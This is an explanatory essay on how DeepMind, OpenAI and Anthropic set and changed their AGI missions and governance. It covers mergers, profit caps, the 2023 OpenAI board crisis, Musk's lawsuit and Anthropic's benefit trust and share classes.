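AlphaFold was a much better test, because biologists had been trying to solve its problem for about fifty years. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known shapes. It also compared each chain with related ones from other species, because amino acids that tend to change together as species evolve probably touch in the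 folded protein. In a 2020 competition whose organisers kept the answers secret, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results. DeepMind later released more than 200 million predictions for anyone to use, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But AlphaFold is narrow AI, so DeepMind solved the problem without first building a general system. This suggests that some of the benefits DeepMind expected from AGI do not require it. Other fields may be harder to treat this way, since few have such a large public collection of correct answers.

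### The merger with Google Brain

Google had another large AI lab throughout these years, Google Brain. Jeff Dean, an engineer famous within the company for building much of its infrastructure, co-founded it in 2011 and led it separately from Hassabis's team. Brain worked more closely with Google's products, including search and advertising. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design used in almost all large language models.

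Google therefore had the central idea behind ChatGPT five years before OpenAI released the chatbot, but did not turn it into a comparable product. Part of the reason was that DeepMind's leaders preferred a different kind of research. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's approach as "all brute force and no intelligence". They expected progress to come from new ideas about how minds work, as the founding plan had said, but OpenAI made a lot of progress by training bigger models on more text.

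ChatGPT's release in November 2022 surprised Google, and executives who feared for its search business declared a "code red". Hassabis told Mallaby a few months later that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer, had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it was combining its two labs as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger the company's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

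The merger settled the question of independence, because DeepMind could no longer easily be separated from Google. It also gave Hassabis more power inside the company than ever, because his group now built the models that Google's products relied on. And it brought DeepMind back to the first half of its mission. Unlike AlphaGo and AlphaFold, a Gemini model can answer questions about law, write software and describe a photograph, so its breadth is much closer to what the founders had in mind in 2010. Commercial competition pushed DeepMind towards general systems at least as strongly as its own research plan had.

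Google caught up for a while. Gemini 3 beat its rivals' models in late 2025, and this time OpenAI declared a code red (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). By August 2026 Google was behind again. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but still hadn't released it. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's best released model ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google's next model, Gemini 4, was also unreleased then, according to ARY News.

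### How the wording changed

In January 2014, DeepMind's one-page website described a company that combined machine learning with neuroscience to build "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". To potential recruits and investors, it talked more boldly of solving intelligence and then everything else. By about 2021, its public mission was "solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity", which replaced "everything else" with a more modest aim.

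The later description on Google DeepMind's website no longer mentions solving intelligence. The group says it is working to build "the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly", and that its technologies could advance science, transform work and improve billions of lives. The description still mentions AGI, as something that AI will "ultimately" become. The group also promises "transformative products", which had little place in the original plan.

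The change in wording follows a change in the organisation, which now has to supply a very large business as well as do science. It may mean little on its own, because companies often rewrite their websites, and a large lab inside Google would naturally describe itself differently from a start-up that had to attract attention. The mission to "solve intelligence" was also vague enough that almost any AI research could serve it.

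### The 2026 change of leadership

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced on 5 August that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and took a new post as Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years and helped to create DQN, the Atari system.

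According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, so Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, as it did under Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu works from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, whereas Hassabis is based in London. His responsibilities include Gemini, longer-term AI research and the Gemini app.

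Hassabis presented the change as a result of success. In the note to staff quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he wrote that he had been working towards AGI his whole life and now felt it was "close at hand". He said he wanted time to think about the big picture and to influence what came next. He still runs Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, and would spend more time there. Pichai said the two had long been discussing such a role.

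In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Others wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave altogether. Engineers also worried that the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remained central and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

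The few engineers who spoke did so anonymously and when morale was low, so their views may not represent the lab's. But the reporting line is on record, and it removes a layer between DeepMind's researchers and Pichai. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis will have few direct reports. He can advise Pichai and Kavukcuoglu about AGI, but he no longer manages the people building it.

The timing suggests that business mattered too. Gemini was late, several well-known researchers had left for rivals, and Dean announced on the same day that he was leaving to start a company. According to ARY News, senior leaders in Google Cloud, which earns most of Google's AI revenue, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented. Alphabet did not explain why these changes happened at once.

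### Did commerce displace the mission?

One argument that the mission was compromised is that the founders wanted AGI to be out of the reach of any single company, and Google can now decide what DeepMind builds and how people use it. The condition about military work has also been weakened. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed a deal letting the US Department of Defense use Gemini for any lawful purpose on its classified networks. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and some of the London staff began campaigning for a union in May.

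Commercial priorities may also have slowed the research. One engineer told Nolan that Google neglected Gemini's coding abilities in 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Models that can write and run software turned out to be the basis for agents that do many other kinds of office work, so this was a mistake about how to build general systems as well as about products. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products, and they put coding first partly because customers would pay for it, so Google's mistake looks more like poor commercial judgement than too much focus on making money.

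There is also good evidence that DeepMind kept pursuing science under Google for a long time. Former colleagues told Reuters that Hassabis often put scientific work ahead of making money and resisted projects that could have brought in revenue. Three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. His allies deny that he neglected the business. Google also paid for years of work on protein folding and then gave the results away, which few companies would have done.

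The opposite reading is that DeepMind could not have pursued its mission anywhere else. Hassabis chose Google for its computers in 2014, and the amount of computing needed to train a leading model has grown enormously since. In his note of August 2026 he argued that Google was the only company with "the full stack", meaning its own infrastructure, cloud service, models and applications. Search and advertising profits pay for all this, so DeepMind could hardly have had the computing power without those businesses. Hill-Smith told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic have to win on the quality of their models, whereas Google could do well without having the best one. That gives Google's researchers some security, but it also gives the company less reason to care whether they reach the frontier.

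DeepMind needed Google's money for the work it did, but that does not mean it had to give up control to get it. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised huge sums without selling themselves outright, though they too came to depend on large technology companies for computing power. That route was much less promising in 2014, when DeepMind sold itself to Google, because few investors believed in AGI and even Thiel had decided not to invest more.

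## Why was OpenAI founded, and what became of its mission?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit lab that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Its founders thought someone would build AGI, and they did not want it to be Google, which owned DeepMind. Within two years they decided donations could not pay for the computers they needed. OpenAI accepted investors in 2019 but capped their profits. In October 2025 it removed the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its mission is still to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but it has weakened or dropped several of the promises it made alongside that mission.

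### A rival to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made many such messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The record is partial because the two sides in the lawsuit chose most of what was released.

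Musk was particularly worried about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had hosted the 2015 meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. The two labs were also competing for staff. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day.

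DeepMind's founders also thought that no single company should control AGI. Hassabis had hoped for a single joint project, whereas OpenAI's founders wanted to spread the technology widely. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and later a leader of OpenAI, told a magazine's fact-checker that AI would be safer if many people had it, because many systems of similar ability could restrain one bad actor.

Within a month of OpenAI's launch, its founders privately regarded open research as temporary. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google to lead its science, agreed that this was a serious concern. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and AI improves very suddenly, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of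 hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to AGI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

### What the founders promised

In his draft of OpenAI's launch announcement, Altman described a non-profit that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no obligation to make money. He wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and not "concentrated in the hands of the few". He also planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI could release technology that might endanger humanity.

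The founders announced $1 billion in funding commitments. Musk had insisted on that figure because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he told Brockman that he would cover whatever other donors did not. Most of the money never came. While OpenAI was purely a non-profit, Musk gave it under $45 million and everyone else together gave over $90 million, according to its own figures reported by Fortune (2024).

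### The quarrel over control

In 2017, OpenAI's work on training a program to play Dota 2, a complicated video game, convinced its founders that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever explained that extra chips had once only let a lab run more experiments at the same time, but now let it run a single experiment a hundred times larger. He wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting its computers. That was nearly twice what OpenAI raised in donations during this period.

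Musk and the others agreed that summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would run it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and full control, and he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose in September. But in his own email, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people.

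Brockman and Sutskever did not believe Musk would give up control once he had it. They wrote to him on 20 September that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and they objected to a structure that would let Musk do so. They also had doubts about Altman and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He would stop paying unless they committed to staying a non-profit, since otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was funding their start-up for free. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

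In early 2018 the founders considered and dropped a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency. Musk then backed a proposal from Karpathy to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales would pay for the research. The others refused, and Musk left the board in February.

### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Altman had sent Musk a draft, which Musk called "fine". The draft defined AGI by "economically-valuable creative work". The final version dropped "creative", so the definition also covered routine work.

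In the Charter, OpenAI made four main commitments. First, it would use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first). Second, it would do the research needed to make AGI safe. Third, it would stay at the cutting edge, because it thought that arguing for good policies would not be enough on its own. Fourth, it would cooperate with other institutions, though it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

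OpenAI's most unusual promise was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If a rival lab announced that it had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could reply that the estimate was too high, that the rival's definition of AGI was too easy, or that the rival did not take safety seriously enough. It could also say that its own chance was 70%, so the rival would not get there first. The promise would bind a lab that wanted to keep it, but because OpenAI would judge all these questions itself, an outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

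### How the profit cap worked

Altman told Musk in March 2019 that OpenAI had created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. The non-profit remained, with no owners and a legal duty to serve its charitable purpose, and its board controlled the new company. Investors and employees could now receive a share of the profits, which a non-profit may not offer, but they signed agreements putting the company's duty to the Charter before their returns. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

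OpenAI capped each investor's return, and in the first round the cap was 100 times the original investment. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the non-profit would get the other $2 billion.

The cap was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The founders had this case in mind, because they thought a company that controlled AGI might earn almost unlimited sums. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was also meant to remove the temptation to "capture value without bound" by deploying something catastrophically dangerous, since an investor who had already reached the limit would gain nothing from another risky product. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could even cancel all the equity if safety required it.

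### The board dismisses Altman

The non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying it no longer had confidence in his leadership. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had raised concerns about his handling of safety and his push to sell products. There were also allegations that he had lied to colleagues.

The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever himself changed sides. Altman returned on 22 November, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

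In their 2017 letter, Brockman and Sutskever disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They argued that a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual in it. The threat to leave was decisive in 2023 because nearly all of OpenAI's employees made it at once and Microsoft had the computers they needed to continue their work. DeepMind's founders had no such alternative in their dispute with Google.

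The episode may prove that the non-profit's control was worthless, or only that the board explained itself badly. It gave the staff almost no reasons, so they had little cause to side with it against a popular chief executive and the value of their own shares. A board with specific evidence of a dangerous system might have done better.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. Critics, including former employees, objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would stay in control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is registered, supervise charities in their states. They negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring in October.

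The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Fletcher School reports that OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, when the whole company was worth over $500 billion. The stake was about 26% of the company then and had fallen to 22.5% by 2026. The foundation also received the right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

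The foundation owns a minority of the company's shares but controls it through the right to appoint and remove its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. These formal powers are substantial, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who are supposed to restrain the company are largely the people who run it. After the 2023 crisis, they also have a reason to hesitate before using their powers against the staff's wishes.

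The change also altered who would benefit if OpenAI built AGI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old caps limited investors and employees to $200 billion in total. We can then compare what the non-profit would receive under the two systems, ignoring its right to extra shares.

| Total profit to share out | Non-profit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
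| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | About $70 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new system leaves the foundation better off than the old one if OpenAI is only a very successful company, but much worse off if OpenAI earns the enormous sums that the cap was designed for. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions he had secured would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". That may be true of the foundation's $130 billion, but the public gave up most of its claim on the largest possible profits.

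### How the mission statement changed

The short version of the mission has changed less than the structure.

| Statement | What OpenAI would do | Who would benefit | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of the launch announcement, 2015 | Advance "digital intelligence" | "humanity as a whole" | No obligation to generate returns |
| Charter, 2018 | "ensure" that AGI is beneficial | "all of humanity" | Not mentioned |
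| Draft of the capped-profit announcement, 2019 | The same, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" | "all of humanity" | Capped returns, explained separately |
| *Our principles*, 2026 | "ensure" that AGI is beneficial | "all of humanity" | Not mentioned |

The mission changed most in 2018, when OpenAI replaced "advance" with "ensure". This made OpenAI responsible for how AGI turns out, rather than for doing research as one lab among many. OpenAI also replaced "digital intelligence" with AGI, a specific goal, and dropped the promise of freedom from financial obligations a year before it took its first investors. The 2019 wording put more weight on OpenAI building AGI itself. In the Charter, OpenAI had also been willing to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it.

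Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its non-profit's tax filings when it restructured. Earlier filings had described AI that "safely benefits humanity". The change made the filings match the mission sentence in OpenAI's public Charter, which had never contained the word. OpenAI put safety in the Charter's next sentence, where it promised to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

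A more important omission is that *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not repeat the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Altman writes instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise, since it covers governments and does not depend on a rival being ahead. But it does not specify what would trigger this collaboration or commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. OpenAI kept the Charter on its website, so it has not formally withdrawn the promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) based its public policy agenda on the new principles.

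### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business for their own benefit. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, according to Scripps News. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also sought damages, and The Decoder (2026) valued the case at $134 billion.

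Musk's lawyer told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and had sued only after starting a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI also argued that his donations came with no conditions. The Next Web puts the donations at about $44 million, while OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts them at $38 million.

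The evidence about OpenAI's founding purpose was awkward for both sides. Musk could point to the launch announcement, to Altman's enthusiasm for the non-profit in September 2017, and to a January 2018 email in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit". But Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it before OpenAI launched, and he had been willing to turn OpenAI into a business he controlled. The emails are much stronger evidence for his claim that the founders promised a charity than for the idea that he objected to profit in principle.

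In another exhibit, an October 2022 email quoted by Willison (2026), Altman told the board that OpenAI should soon release a language model that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In 2015 the founders had presented wide access to AI as a protection against concentrated power, but Altman was now recommending it partly as a way to hold back competitors.

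The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On 18 May, its nine members took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped in any wrongdoing, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff counted against him. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

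Fortune (2026) reports that the time limit for suing was three years. Musk had filed the case in August 2024, so it mattered whether he knew enough to sue before August 2021. He argued that he had discovered the wrongdoing later. But Altman had sent him the plan for the capped-profit company in March 2019, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. He did not call the change "a bait and switch" until October 2022, when he saw that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion.

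Musk called the result a precedent for looting charities and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal would be hard to win.

Musk's companies have brought other cases against OpenAI, but these concern competition, not the founding mission. A judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports an appeal. In March 2027, a Texas jury is due to hear a separate claim that OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple has already settled, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

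### Did OpenAI need to change?

OpenAI's defence is that it could not pursue its mission without investors. Donations had brought in roughly $135 million over several years, and even Musk told the founders in December 2018 that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He said that without a dramatic change, their chance of mattering next to Google was 0%. The following years confirmed the argument about cost. OpenAI succeeded by training ever larger models, which required more money than any charity has ever raised.

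OpenAI's critics reply that its mission never required it to build AGI first. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", but to make sure AGI goes well. The campaigners argue that the founders chose a non-profit because they thought a company with profit motives would build AGI in a way that harmed the public. The law requires a non-profit to put its public purpose first, but it lets the directors of a public benefit corporation balance that purpose against shareholders' interests. On this view, OpenAI raised the money by giving up the legal protection that had justified its existence.

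The founders answered this in the Charter by arguing that a lab without leading systems would have little influence over how others built AGI. This is plausible, since OpenAI's models have shaped the whole industry and few people would care about its views on safety if it had remained a small research group. But the argument can justify almost any compromise, because there is always a competitor to keep up with.

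The need for capital also explains the first change of structure better than the second. OpenAI raised billions from Microsoft while the cap was in place, so investors were willing to accept a limit on their profits. By 2025 it wanted tens of billions, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring. If OpenAI had kept the cap, it might have raised less money and could then have fallen behind Google.

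## Why did researchers leave to found Anthropic, xAI and other new labs?

Many founders of the newer AGI labs had worked at an older one. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they no longer trusted its leaders, and founded Anthropic the following year. Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped to found. Some later founders wanted to do research without pressure to release products, and others thought the big labs were relying on the wrong methods.

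| Lab | Main founders | Previous employer | Announced | Stated aim | Legal form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others | OpenAI | 2021 | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Public benefit corporation | Joined the stock market in November 2026 |
| xAI | Elon Musk and a team of researchers | Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and others | 2023 | Understand the universe | Benefit corporation until 2024 | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
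| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | OpenAI (Sutskever and Levy) | 2024 | Build safe superintelligence and nothing else | Ordinary company | Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and colleagues | OpenAI | 2025 | Make AI easier to understand and customise, and more capable | Public benefit corporation | Launched its first product in October 2025 |
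| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Meta | 2025 | Build AI that understands the physical world | Ordinary company | Raised about $1 billion in March 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Google DeepMind | 2026 | Build superintelligence that learns from its own experience | Ordinary company | Raised more than $1 billion in 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three others | Google | 2026 | Automate research | Public benefit corporation | Began in August 2026 with Google's backing |

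### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016 and led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said he left because he had come to think that OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and did not hold the values they claimed. People often say he left over safety, but he said disagreements about it would not have been enough, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. According to The Decoder, he had also realised that leading the GPT-3 project gave him little say over governance, safety studies or the release of models.

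The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a longer account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Some episodes concern the mission. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning. Other episodes support his complaint about honesty. In 2018 Altman promised him that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, but Amodei later learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. After that, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of plotting against him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it.

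But much of the quarrel was about status. Amodei refused to let Brockman work on the language models, thought he got too little credit for his own work, and was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board. He was demanding power, although anyone who distrusted the chief executive might have done the same.

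In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He, Daniela and nearly a dozen others then left.

### The case for a safety-minded lab at the frontier

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. When it appointed a new trustee, Anthropic described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". Only the legal purpose assumes that Anthropic will develop advanced AI, since a company could also help to bring about a safe transition by refusing to build something.

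Anthropic's founders therefore had to explain why they were building a technology they feared. They argued that other companies would build powerful AI whatever Anthropic did, so it was better for some of the leading developers to be careful ones. They also thought that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. Their third argument was that a leading lab can influence the rest of the industry. Amodei told Bloomberg Originals that if the trustworthy companies agree on good standards and make up most of the industry, the untrustworthy ones will have little choice but to follow.

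The main objection is that every new lab speeds up the race. Suppose two labs each plan to spend a year testing a new model. Then a third lab starts up that might release a similar model in six months. The first two have a reason to cut their testing short, even if the third is just as careful, because they cannot be sure what it will do. The third lab also attracts investors and trains more people to build such systems.

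Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back, in part to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In this case, Anthropic lost a lead by waiting and did not slow the other labs for long.

The argument that someone else will build AGI anyway is harder to make now that Anthropic is one of the leaders. It is a good reason for a small lab to join a race it cannot stop, but a company near the front helps to set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails, a warning those rivals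 could also give about Anthropic.

One test of Anthropic's commitment is what it has given up. Amodei has said that delaying models for safety reasons cost the company several hundred million dollars, according to a profile accompanying the interview. That is small compared with its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it would have mattered more when the company was smaller. In early 2026, Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of AI in war, and the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon business. The dispute is evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for a principle, but not that it would let a competitor overtake it. Anthropic also has a stronger case for having very capable models to study than for releasing them first.

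### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's founders had seen how much depended on who controlled OpenAI, and they gave outsiders partial control of their own company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who advised the company on the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Their power over the board grew gradually, and they now appoint and can remove four of its seven directors.

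The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, described relying on five people in this way as "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders' role could protect the mission or make the trustees less independent.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office in October 2026, when one seat was vacant. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. They are experienced and appear independent, but none of them made their name in AI safety, one of the fields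 of expertise Anthropic says the trust should have. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

The trust's majority on the board has also been fragile. The trust first gained a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty by October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including both Amodeis. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie between the two groups.

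Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest share sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). For the listing, it created several classes of shares that separate voting rights from rights to profits.

| Holder | Votes attached to its shares | Do those shares carry a claim on profits? |
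|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most other matters, including the other three directors | No, but the founders also own ordinary shares |
| Employees other than the founders | A vote on a few specified matters | No, but they can own ordinary shares too |
| Public investors and other holders of ordinary shares | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
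| Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders keep their 50.1% even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their special share follows the public's votes. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that a hostile investor could not replace them all at once.

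If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, the trustees could not forbid it. The filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They could ask the four directors they chose to intervene, and replace those directors if they refused. The new majority could then order the chief executive to stop the release, or dismiss him. This might work if managers planned the release months ahead, but it would probably be too slow if the trustees learned of the danger the week before. Frazier found no explicit rule that managers must leave such a decision to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit authority to halt a release.

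It is also unclear how easily others could remove the trust. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch complained that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end it. In a post, loops found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is private. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors would find it hard to do so without them, so the trust protects the mission better from investors than from the people who run Anthropic.

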